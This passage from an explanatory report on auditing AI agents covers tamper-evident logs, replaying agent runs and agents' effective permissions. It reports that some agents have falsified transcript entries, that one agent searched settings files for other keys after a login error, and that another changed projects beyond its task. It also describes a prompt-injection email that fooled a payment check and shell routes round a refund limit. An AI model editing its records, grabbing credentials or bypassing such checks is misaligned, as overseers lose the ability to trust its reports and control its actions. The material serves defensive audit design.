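Even if the supplier's file has all the right fields, the owner needs a reason to believe them. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: no protection, an append-only log, a hash chain, and signed entries. An append-only log accepts new entries and stops anyone with ordinary access from changing old ones. The owner must still trust whoever administers the storage, because that person could change old entries and nothing in a copy of the file would reveal it.

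A hash chain puts the evidence into the file. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the entry at position i, h_{i-1} is the previous hash and H is the hash function. In a toy version, each entry is the amount of a refund. H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 1.

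| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 for order 1187 | 31 × 1 + 140 = 171 | 171 |
| 2 | $30 for another customer | 31 × 171 + 30 = 5,331 | 331 |
| 3 | $140 for order 1187 again | 31 × 331 + 140 = 10,401 | 401 |

If somebody changes entry 1 to $40 and leaves the rest alone, a checker computes 31 × 1 + 40 = 71 but finds 171 in the file, and the mismatch shows that something is wrong. If the forger also changes the stored hash to 71, the hash for entry 2 no longer matches, because it now comes out as 231 and the file has 331. The forger has to recalculate every later hash, which changes the last one from 401 to 301, so anyone who had noted 401 would notice.

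The toy function is easy to cheat because a refund of $1,140 gives the same first hash as one of $140. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

A digital signature also proves who vouched for the log. The supplier signs the last hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who rewrites the file can recalculate the hashes but can't sign the new last hash. Nian and colleagues note that a late signature is weaker, because it can't rule out changes made before the supplier signed.

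These measures do little to constrain the supplier, who holds both the log and the key. To hide the second refund, the supplier can delete entry 3, and the two remaining entries still pass every check. It could also delete entry 2, recalculate the hash of the last entry as 441 and sign that. According to Help Net Security, a chain held by its owner can show that no record was altered after it was written, but not that every record was written. Even the assurance about alterations depends on the owner's honesty, because an owner who can rebuild the chain after a deletion can also do so after changing an amount.

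Closing this gap requires a witness outside the supplier's control who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. Suppose the shop's accountant receives "3 entries, 401" at four o'clock. If the supplier later produces a log with only two entries, or one whose third hash differs, the accountant can show that the log was changed. The log can still grow, because a checker can recalculate the hashes of the first three entries and compare the third with 401. A draft standard submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, builds on the same idea and doesn't assume the log's keeper can be trusted. Witnesses check that each new signed summary of the log is consistent with the earlier ones, then publish their own signatures where the keeper can't change them.

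The scale that Nian and colleagues use stops at signatures, so a record could reach the top level even if only its operator holds a copy. That might be enough for a company worried about intruders, but not for a shop owner who suspects the supplier.

A witness protects entries only once it has received their hash. If it collects a hash each night, the supplier can rewrite that day's entries until then. A witness also doesn't check whether the entries are true. The developers of *arcaeon ledger*, a small logging tool, warn that "a tamper-evident record of a hallucination is still a hallucination with a checksum". The owner can test the entries against other sources, such as the payment company's own list of refunds. If that list shows two refunds for the order and the supplier's log shows one, the log is incomplete, even if its hashes are valid.

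### The Copilot files that left no entry

No hash chain or witness can protect an entry that the software never wrote. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes read a file and returned its contents without recording the access in the customer's audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he found the fault by chance while testing one of the company's features. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported it a year earlier.

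Korman reported the fault on 4 July. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. According to Korman, it also said it would not issue a CVE, the public reference number for a security flaw, because customers did not need to install anything. On a 14 August call, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the fault. heise online likewise reported in *AI assistant* that the company had known for months without informing affected customers or the public.

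The fix closed the flaw for everyone, but it could not restore entries missing from existing logs. Microsoft's reason therefore makes sense only if the open flaw was the sole harm. Organisations use these logs to investigate departing employees, show who opened medical records and provide evidence in lawsuits. A customer who doesn't know about the gap may take a missing entry as proof that nobody opened the file.

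Korman found the gap by doing something that should have been logged and then looking for the entry. Customers can run the same test deliberately, although a few successful tests can't show that the log is complete. Datadog Security Labs found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, where some administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged produced no events.

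### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

The software that writes the record also needs protection from the agent. A model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write each record to a store the agent can't modify. Many agents lack this separation. Claude Code's transcript, for example, is a text file the agent could edit. Some agents have falsified entries in their transcripts, as the section on hidden behaviour describes.

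Halo-record runs inside the agent program, so a developer can install it with one line of code. But if the agent gains control of that program, it could skip an entry or supply a false one before the hash chain protects it. The package can also collect records from gateways between the agent and its tools, where a recorder is harder to bypass. A gateway recorder works best when the agent has no other route to the tool. If the agent can run a script that contacts the payment company directly, the gateway won't record the refund.

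An attacker can also mislead an automatic check without touching the recorder, by controlling text that the agent reads. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allows payments only to recipients the agent has already seen in account data. When an attacker planted a line in an email that looked like an entry in the customer's account, the rule accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. When the researchers changed the rule to accept only recipients that appeared in the results of a lookup the agent had made itself, the figure fell to zero, and the rule caught just as many attacks as before. An attacker who controlled the system that answers the lookup could still defeat the revised rule.

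### Evidence from scans, gateways and missing logs

Nian and colleagues argue that auditors need help at three stages. Engineers can look for gaps in the code before deployment, the harness can check and record actions during a run, and investigators can work with whatever evidence survives afterwards. The paper offers one body of evidence for each stage, all from tools the researchers built.

For the stage before deployment, Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They use security as a proxy for auditability, which the scan did not measure, reasoning that a system without basic protections is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project could have many security flaws and good logs, or the reverse.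 The count may also be too high. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, a later version of the same tool reported 680 problems, and an automatic review dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

Aegis is a gateway that checks each tool call during a run, before the call executes, and then allows it, blocks it or asks a human. It signs each decision and stores it in a hash chain. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a model often takes to respond. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers chose the attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Aegis would stop attacks designed to get past it. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

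For a long task, false alarms may matter more than the delay. Over 300 tool calls, Aegis would add about two and a half seconds and, at the rate in this test, three or four false alarms. Human approval of a single alarm could take longer than all the checks combined.

Writing the record takes even less time than checking the calls. Shah and Kathrotia measured median delays of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven kinds of record and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. That excludes the full text of conversations and documents, which the harness has to store separately, and screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes. Any check that requires another model call adds much more delay.

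Nian and colleagues tested a way to work out, after a run, which of several agents wrote each part of a text when no log survives. Each agent's output carries a faint statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all labels identifying the agents, it attributed only 21% to 24% correctly, though other methods managed at most about 4%. The method can help identify an author, but it can't restore a missing approval or show that anyone tampered with a log.

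Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not audited a deployed system from start to finish, with real violations to find and all five conditions measured together. Their evidence comes from open-source projects, so it supports few conclusions about commercial products, but it does suggest that the main components of a good record are practical. Whether a company could combine them and give an auditor a reliable answer remains untested.

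### Whether monitoring or blocking would be enough

Monitoring software gives developers detailed traces of every run, but Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard can show prompts and tool names and still leave out approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against changes. Existing tools can carry much of this missing information. Developers can add an approval field to an OpenTelemetry span, and halo-record can turn spans into a hash-chained log. But someone has to set this up before the incident, and an outsider still needs a reason to trust the result.

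A stronger objection is that blocking harmful actions matters more than recording them. If the refund tool had refused the second payment, the shop would have kept its $140 and the owner would have had much less to investigate. Nian and colleagues agree that blocking is important but argue that records are still needed. Someone may have to explain why the system blocked an action, what happened when it allowed one, or who overrode a block.

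Blocking also depends on records, because a tool can refuse a second refund only if it can look up the first. In the banking tests, a rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. The rule that checked whether the agent had already seen the recipient flagged 24% of harmless runs and still caught 70% of the successful attacks. Blocking works only against problems that somebody anticipated. If the shop limited individual refunds to $100, an agent that mistakenly paid the same $90 refund twice would pass the check both times.

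Nian and colleagues consider the objection that safer models will make auditing unnecessary. They reply that failures can also come from a faulty tool, a changed service or a mistaken human approval. Others object that auditing costs too much or invades privacy. Nian and colleagues suggest, in part, recording less and removing or encrypting sensitive details, but the paper does not show which of these methods would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

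To make systems easier to compare, they propose an Auditability Card, a short form that developers would publish with an agent. It has six questions:

- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases of a run does it cover?
- Which rules can a program check from the record?
- How far back can an auditor trace responsibility?
- What protects the record from changes?
- What happens when logs are missing?

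According to the paper's sample card for Aegis, the system has no built-in way to recover missing logs and depends on outside evidence. Before signing a contract, the shop owner could ask a supplier to fill in the card. But the answers would be the supplier's own claims, so the owner should also refund a test order and check that the payment, its amount and its approval appear in the record.

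## Can an agent's run be replayed?

A good record would show the shop owner that the agent refunded order 1187 twice, but it might not show what led to the second refund. If the owner gave the agent the same emails again to find out, it might handle them correctly, which would prove little, or it might refund the customer a third time.

### Why the same task rarely runs the same way twice

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software that serves the model picks one. Normally it picks at random, favoring more likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, and many developers assume this makes the output repeatable.

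A model often doesn't give the same answer to the same input, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. If a machine kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups the additions. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that varying batch sizes are the main reason nearly all model services give varying answers. An agent's next step can therefore depend on how busy the provider is.

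*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds over thousands of answers. Differences were rare and occurred mostly at a small number of positions in the text. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers can make a model's output exactly repeatable by giving up some server capacity. That is up to the provider, because customers don't control the batches or the hardware.

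The provider may also change the model without changing its name. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Tools and data change too. By the afternoon, the shop's order page may list the first refund and a login may have expired. Some harnesses write the date into the prompt, so the same task starts from different text on different days. Small differences matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because one changed word in a search can bring back a different document, and the model bases its next action on that document.

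Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured how much runs vary on simulated bank work, such as deciding what to do about a suspicious transaction. The ICLR 2026 conference version covered 74 combinations of model and task with 12 models. It reported that small models repeated themselves perfectly and that models with consistent outputs tended to rely more on the evidence. The October 2026 revision keeps 12 combinations and 2,957 runs. It drops the second finding and explains that the score for reliance on evidence had only recorded whether an answer matched the expected label. It also drops one of the three tasks, whose totals and labels were inconsistent. In the remaining data, one combination reached the same decision in every trial on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

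In a follow-up, Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 cases three times. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's reached the most common decision for the case. Only 52% and 45% followed the most common path when the comparison included the inputs and results of each tool call. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order every time and always passed the problem to a human. But one run searched the history using a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. A customer who saw only the decisions would miss this difference.

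### Four procedures called replay

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, calls the word "replay" overloaded. Developers use it for at least four procedures.

| Procedure | What runs | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record back | Nothing | What did the agent do, according to the record? | Anything nobody recorded, or why the model chose a step |
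| Rebuilding the state at a step | Only the code that applies logged events | What information did the agent have at that moment? | State that the log doesn't contain |
| Re-executing with recorded answers | The harness, with stored answers in place of models and tools | How did these answers lead to these actions? Would repaired code act differently? | Whether the model would choose the same way again |
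| Live rerun, or a fork with one thing changed | Everything, or everything after a chosen step | How often does this happen? Does the change make a difference? | What happened in the original run |

Reading the record back is safe, takes little compute, and lets the owner answer some hypothetical questions. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that checks old requests against a new rule without executing them or calling the model again. The owner could lower the approval limit to $50 and count how many of last month's refunds would have needed human approval. The count leaves out any refund missing from the record, and comparing several records doesn't reveal a gap they share. When Khatchadourian deleted every tool call from the stored records of 48 runs, repeats of the same case still matched perfectly.

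Rebuilding the state requires a log of every change, much as a bank can work out an account's balance on any date from its deposits and withdrawals. If e_t is the event at step t, the new state follows from the old one:

s_t = apply(s_{t-1}, e_t)

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, an agent system that writes its log first and computes the rest of its state from it, including the rules that the agent follows. Most harnesses keep their state in several places and write a log on the side. Each event in ActiveGraph's log records the component that produced it and, usually, the earlier event that triggered it. In the demonstration included with the software, the agent writes memos on three companies in 671 events, and a reader can trace each claim back to a particular model call.

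Bernstein's *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the guide to a tool that coordinates programming agents, describes a command that rebuilds a run's state up to any chosen step. With a log that allows this, the owner could rebuild the state just before the second refund at 15:40 and look for the confirmation of the first. This works only if the log includes everything that the harness sent to the model. Rebuilding the state also gets slower as the log grows, and Nakajima notes that ActiveGraph has to process a log of a million events from the beginning.

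### How record and replay works

In the strict sense, replay means running the harness again with recorded answers in place of live models and tools. Developers already test ordinary web software this way. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a version for the company's own agent software, which saves the requests and answers in a file called a cassette. The general procedure is:

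1. During the original run, a recorder sits between the harness and everything outside it. It stores each request and answer in order.
2. For the replay, the harness starts again from the same task, files and settings, with no network connection.
3. When the harness sends a request, the replay software computes a key from it and looks for a recorded request with the same key.
4. If it finds one, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it stops and reports where the two runs diverged.

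The key determines which requests count as the same. Bernstein computes it from the model, the prompt, the provider, the temperature and the maximum output length. An earlier version used only the model and the prompt, so a recording made at one temperature could be mistaken for a run at another.

Identical requests are harder to replay correctly. The shop's agent requested a $140 refund for order 1187 twice and received two confirmations with different reference numbers. On replay, software that stores one answer per key would return the same confirmation both times, so the double payment would look like a single payment with a repeated message. Bernstein, which records model calls, queues the answers to identical requests and returns them in their original order. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) instead includes the preceding step in the key, so the same request at two points in a run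 has two keys.

What a recorder can capture depends on where it sits in the system. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which intercepts an agent's network traffic, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, point out that a network recorder misses steps that never use the network, such as a search through local files. They instead wrap individual functions and store their inputs and outputs. This captures more, but developers have to wrap every function that matters.

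The recorder must also keep the tool results themselves, because a log that holds only their hashes has nothing to return to the agent during a replay. A later *NovaFabric* paper (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own less detailed recording modes. Halo-record, which leaves out raw values to protect customers, would have the same problem. The *NovaFabric* paper also notes that its system reports network connections during a replay but does not block them. Blocking is much safer for an agent that can spend money, because a report might arrive after the payment.

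### Why the run repeats exactly, and when it doesn't

The argument that a replay must match the original is a proof by induction. Let s_t be the harness's state at step t, and let f be the code that turns a state into the next request, q_t. The code g then combines the state with the answer, a_t:

q_t = f(s_t)

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)

Both runs start from the same state, s_0. If they are in the same state at step t, f produces the same request, the key matches, and the replay software returns the recorded answer. g then receives the same two inputs as in the original run and produces the same next state, so the runs also match at step t+1 and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. The model's randomness no longer matters because it affected only the answers, which now come from the recording. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for code that is deterministic and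 receives no hidden input.

The proof fails if f or g depends on anything besides its listed inputs. Nakajima therefore forbids ActiveGraph's components from directly reading the clock or generating random numbers, from contacting the outside world except through recorded tools, and from relying on shared data that changes between calls. The software does not enforce these rules in advance. Code that breaks them works normally in the original run, but a strict replay stops at the first event that differs.

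A timeout could mislead the shop owner. Suppose the payment company took 40 seconds to confirm the first refund, and the harness gave up after 30 seconds and sent the request again. In a replay the stored answer arrives at once, so the harness never retries and the owner sees one refund. Every request in the replay would match a recorded one, so to catch the discrepancy the software would have to check for unused recorded answers or compare the two runs event by event, as Nakajima's strict mode does.

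Two papers from November 2026 found hidden inputs of this kind in test environments. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) copied an environment partway through a run and then resumed the copies. A fixed program, not a model, chose the actions, and the environment made tools fail at random. The copies had the same hash as the original state, but the resumed run differed from the original continuation in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copy had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 runs matched. The copies had matched each other throughout and the task's final score never changed, so only a comparison with the original could expose the fault.

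In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched on all their checks, and 68 matched when the researchers reset the random-number generator before every step. Most of the gap came from text about when login tokens expired. In four cases, the printed output and the task's verdict matched but the databases held different data, so an engineer who compared only the printed output would accept those runs as faithful replays.

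### What agrepl's perfect score measures

Mudasiru replayed runs from five workloads 250 times in total. Every replay reproduced its recording, for a fidelity of 1.0, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. The time saving is expected because models take seconds to answer, while a stored answer is available almost immediately. agrepl's documentation describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution".

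The induction argument implies a perfect score whenever the harness's code is deterministic and the recorder captures all its inputs. The result therefore mainly shows that these conditions held in five workloads, and repeating each workload many times adds little. Syed and Silaghi report a similar check, in which strict replay made no outside calls in 155 observations. No model took part in the replays, so neither result shows whether a model would make the same decision again.

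For programming agents, an outsider can apply a different test that needs only the log of the run and the starting code. A run passes if applying the logged edits to that code produces exactly the files the run left behind, and repeating the logged commands prints the same output, byte for byte. If both hold, the log accounts for the finished code. If a command prints something different, the run depended on something outside the log, such as an installed package or a network service.

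Many genuine runs would fail that test, because commands often print times or temporary file names. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 26 rules to ignore such details when reconstructing a programming agent's runs, but succeeded with only 70 of 94. The other 24 printed values that varied between executions.

### Finding the faulty step without paying again

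With a full recording, the owner's engineer can replay the shop's run offline. The harness requests the first refund and receives the stored confirmation. It works through the other emails, compacts the context and requests the second refund. No money moves, because neither request reaches the payment company. The engineer can pause before the second request and read the context, which holds the customer's question and a summary that omits the confirmation. The engineer would therefore know to examine the compaction step, which ran well before the payment.

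Chawla and Koul use an invented example of a stockbroker's agent to show how to test a repair. A user asks to sell $1,000 of stock, but the agent enters 1,000 as the number of shares. At $190 a share, it sells $190,000 worth, and the broker's system reports success. The recording shows that the model produced the number 1,000 and the tool received it. Chawla and Koul then change the tool to reject such an order and run it against the model's recorded mistake. The shop's engineer could use the same method to test a refund tool that checks for earlier refunds. Asking the live model again would be a poor test because it might not repeat the mistake, which would leave the new check untested.

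A careless live rerun would use the same email, the same summary and the shop's real payment key. If the model made the same choice again, the customer would receive another $140, for a total of $420. A replay that mixes recorded and live parts carries the same risk because, as Chawla and Koul warn, a live tool has real effects even when the rest of the run is recorded.

An engineer can avoid this by replacing the payment tool with a stub, which logs each request and returns a recorded or invented answer. A sandbox keeps the agent's changes to files and databases on a separate copy. The engineer should also keep the shop's real payment key out of the test environment, so that the payment request fails if the stub is forgotten.

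Idempotency keys protect the live system as well. The caller attaches an identifier to each request, and if a second request has the same identifier, the payment company returns the first result without paying again. If the harness generates a random identifier for each tool call, this protects against an automatic retry of that call. But if the model requests the refund twice, as in the compaction scenario, each request gets its own identifier and both payments go out. If the harness instead builds the identifier from the order and the item, the second request has no effect. That could also block a legitimate second refund for the same item, so the owner has to decide which refunds count as duplicates.

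### Forking a run to test a cause

The replay shows where the confirmation went missing but doesn't prove that this caused the second payment, since the model might have paid again anyway. To test this, the engineer can fork the run, which means copying it up to a chosen step, changing one thing and letting the live model continue. In ActiveGraph, forking a 200-step run at step 150 requires new model calls only from that step on, because the earlier steps reuse recorded answers.

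In the shop, the engineer would fork the run just before the second payment and replace the payment tool with a stub. One group of continuations would use the original summary, and another would use the summary with the line "Order 1187: $140 refunded" added. Each group needs many continuations because the model's choices vary. If the agent paid again in 18 of 20 continuations with the original summary but in only 1 of 20 with the added line, that would be strong evidence that the missing line caused the second payment. A third group with an irrelevant line of the same length would test whether any extra text makes a second payment less likely.

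Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should use experiments of this kind to support claims about why an agent failed. Before relying on a fork, researchers should also measure how closely the restored run matches the original. The paper lists several methods that already restart agents from the middle of a run, but none reports that measurement.

An obvious alternative is to have a person or another model read the transcript and point out the mistake. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works. They restarted a programming agent many times from successive steps of its failed runs and estimated its chance of success from each step:

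V(h_t) = Pr(success | history up to step t, remaining budget)

The step with the largest drop in V, the agent's chance of success, is the one that did most to lose the task. Four strong models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same transcripts and marked the first mistake. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps and found no drop in the chance of success at 64 of them. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. Restarting at a point chosen from the measurements raised the agent's expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had marked did not help.

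These results come from 47 failed runs on at most 21 tasks, because the method is informative only when the agent sometimes succeeds. It also took an average of 331 continuations per failed run. A shop wouldn't run that many over $280, although it might be able to afford the smaller experiment with the summary.

Complete reruns provide weaker evidence. *Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures by teams of cooperating agents, with the model at temperature zero. Starting the task again produced the same failure 68% of the time, and holding the earlier steps fixed with recorded answers raised this to 81%. A single change at a suspicious step solved 20% of the failed tasks, while up to three complete new attempts solved at most 6.9%. Most reruns that avoided the original failure must therefore have failed in some other way, so a developer who changes a prompt,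 reruns the task and no longer sees the old error may not have fixed anything.

### Logging actions before they run

If a harness logs each action only after running it, a crash in between can leave a refund that was paid but doesn't appear in the log. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta that writes every action to a shared log before the action runs. The model proposes an action, and the harness logs it as an intention. Programs called voters examine the intention and log their votes, and another program logs a decision to commit or abort. A separate component, the executor, carries out the action and logs the result only after a commit. In the strictest version, the executor runs on separate infrastructure without permission to write votes or decisions, so an agent that gains control of it can't approve its own actions.

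For the double refund, the log would contain the intention to pay $140 before any money moved. If the system crashed during the payment, the owner would find a committed intention without a result, so the payment may or may not have gone out. A harness that repeated unfinished actions after a restart could cause a double refund even if the model made no mistake. LogAct's executor instead logs that it has restarted, and the model then proposes ways to find out what happened, such as asking the payment company. These proposals also go through the voters. The part of the system that talks to the model can be replayed exactly, because the log contains the model's outputs.

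Logging takes little storage. A 30-second task produced about 80 kilobytes of log, of which 70 were the system prompt. Voting can reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. In AgentDojo's security tests, 48.2% of attacks succeeded against a model from 2024. A voter with fixed rules cut this to 1.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could override the rules, brought task completion back up to 78.4%. The researchers had based the rules on the model's behaviour in the same tests, so the rules would probably be less effective against new attacks.

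### What a replay can't restore

Neither a replay nor a fork can undo a payment. A replay also can't restore the outside world, because an old tool result records only what a service returned at the time. Syed and Silaghi write that if a payment goes through but the database fails before it stores the result, their software can't tell whether it is safe to send the payment again. The payment company's records could settle that, but many outside systems, such as an email server, may not offer a reliable way to check.

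Bernstein's method also assumes that the model received exactly what the harness sent, but the provider can change the context on its servers. In its repeatable modes, Bernstein asks for automatic compaction to stay off. If the provider reports a change to the context anyway, Bernstein logs it and the check on the run fails. If a connection can't detect such changes, Bernstein logs that too, so that nobody mistakes a lack of logged changes for evidence that nothing changed.

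OpenAI's encrypted compaction item also limits experiments, because an engineer can't edit a line inside it. To test whether the missing confirmation caused the second refund, the engineer could only add the confirmation in a new message after the item, which is a slightly different experiment. The engineer also can't test the original model after the provider withdraws it, but can still replay its recorded answers.

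## How can anyone find out what an agent is allowed to do?

Replaying the shop's run could show how the agent came to pay $140 twice, but not how much more it could have paid. That depends on its permissions. Suppose the payment key accepts refunds of up to $5,000 on any order, and the agent also has a shell, a tool that runs any command on its computer. "Allowed" could then mean four different things:

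| Meaning of "allowed" | Where the owner can look | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The settings permit it | The agent's instructions and configuration files | Refunds of up to $100 without approval |
| The agent can in fact do it | Its keys and tools, and the systems it can reach | Refunds of up to $5,000 on any order, and any command on its computer |
| The owner meant it to happen | The owner's own account of the task | One refund for each valid complaint |
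| The agent has already done it | The action record | Two refunds of $140 for one order |

An agent's permissions often differ from what its user meant to allow. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the developer hadn't intended. Granting too little access is easier to notice, because the agent soon fails at its task.

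### Working out effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are everything that its credentials, tools and reachable systems allow, minus whatever a check outside the model blocks:

effective permissions = reachable actions − blocked actions

An instruction in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's permissions. The model may misread it, lose it in compaction or follow a conflicting instruction in a customer's email. Instructions do make some actions less likely. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) cites a test in which removing one sentence about the agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%, though the agent was able to take those actions with or without the sentence.

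The shop agent's effective permissions include:

- refunding any order, up to $5,000 at a time, without anyone's approval
- refunding the same order again
- using the shell to send requests straight to the payment company, which skips any check inside the refund tool
- reading and changing every file its user account can open, possibly including its own instructions and transcript
- sending customers' details to any website the computer can reach
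- using any other key or password it finds on the computer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other keys.

The task needs much less:

- looking up the orders of the customer who wrote in
- refunding one of those orders once, up to $100 and never more than the customer paid
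- asking the owner to approve anything larger
- replying to that customer

If the refund tool had a $100 check but the key stayed on the agent's computer, the agent could bypass the check by contacting the payment company through the shell. The owner's engineer could move the key to a separate program on another machine, which would check the amount, the order, earlier refunds and any approval before paying. The agent could then run any command without getting past the limit.

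To test the limit, the engineer can take the agent's key and request a $101 refund directly from the payment company, using a test order. If the company issues the refund, the agent has that permission, whatever its instructions. The owner can't test the limit by asking the agent for the refund, because a refusal may come from the model, which could approve the same request next time.

### Written rules with nothing behind them

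Many developers write security rules into CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of standing instructions. Yan collected 481 public examples in August 2026. A program picked out 4,661 lines with words such as "must" or "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The model also judged whether Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce each rule without extra code. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 lines. Between 4.4% and about 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly a match was defined.

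A reader can't tell from the file which rules these are. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match, because a deny rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none, because permission rules match commands and file paths but can't read the content of a commit. Some teams may enforce such rules with their own scripts, so the 4.4% doesn't measure how many rules are enforced. The sample consists mostly of recent, little-known projects.

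Experts can misread the controls. Yan's reference table described one Claude Code setting as restricting which folders the agent can access, when it grants access to additional folders. Yan found the error after the labelling and checked that it had not changed any result. The table was also imprecise about a list of allowed websites. The sandbox blocks sites that aren't on the list only if the developer also turns on a stricter setting.

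### What an inspector can read about each control

| Control | What it limits | What an inspector can read | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-token scopes | What a credential can do at an outside service | A short list, available from the service | Broad categories, often without amounts |
| Tool allow-lists | Which tools or commands run without a question | Lines in a settings file | One allowed command may be able to run all the others |
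| Sandbox | Which files and websites a command can reach | The configuration, and the result of a test | It may cover only some of the agent's tools |
| Approval prompts | Single actions | The prompt and the recorded answer | The person may not have read the prompt |
| Delegation tokens | What an agent can do for a named user | User, agent, scopes and expiry time | The user may not have wanted this action |
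| Policies judged by a model | Any action that reaches the model | The written criteria, and the verdict if the harness keeps it | The criteria don't settle the verdict |

When someone connects an agent to an outside service, the service issues an access token whose scopes list what the holder can do. Scopes are easy to read, but they describe access in broad terms. Someone who learns that a shop's agent has "write" access to payments still doesn't know whether it can issue refunds, change prices or both. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well such categories describe what tools do. Three people labelled 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. Mapping each tool to "read", "write" or "admin" reproduced the full set of labels for only 16.7% of tools, although it got the main action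 right for 75.8%. A language model that read the tools' descriptions reproduced the full set for 72.5% and got the main action right for 90%.

An allow-list can look narrower than it is. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python command without asking. Python programs can delete files, contact websites and start other programs, so Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every command. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written a standing rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and most of those rules were at least this broad.

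If an agent uses the owner's own token, the payment company can't tell the agent from the owner. A delegation token names both the user and the agent acting for them, and an IETF standard from 2020 has a field for each. The payment company's own records could then show which refunds came from the agent, though not whether the owner wanted a particular refund. If the token uses a common readable format, anyone with a copy can decode these fields in seconds. Other tokens are random strings, and only the service that issued them can look up what they permit.

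### How 21 proposed systems handle permissions

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. The group ranked permission frameworks for agents as the field's third most important priority. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set limits. It compares how users state a policy (specification), how the software turns that statement into internal rules (derivation), and how it detects violations (enforcement).

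| Step | Approaches among the 21 systems (some use more than one) |
|---|---|
| Specification | Plain language in 6, a choice from fixed options in 5, security labels on data in 3. In 5, the user states nothing |
| Derivation | The user's own choice, unchanged, in 9. A model predicts the policy in 7 and translates the user's words in 4 |
| Enforcement | Fixed code in 12. A model judges each action in 3, a model writes new checking code for each task in 3, and the user decides each time in 3 |

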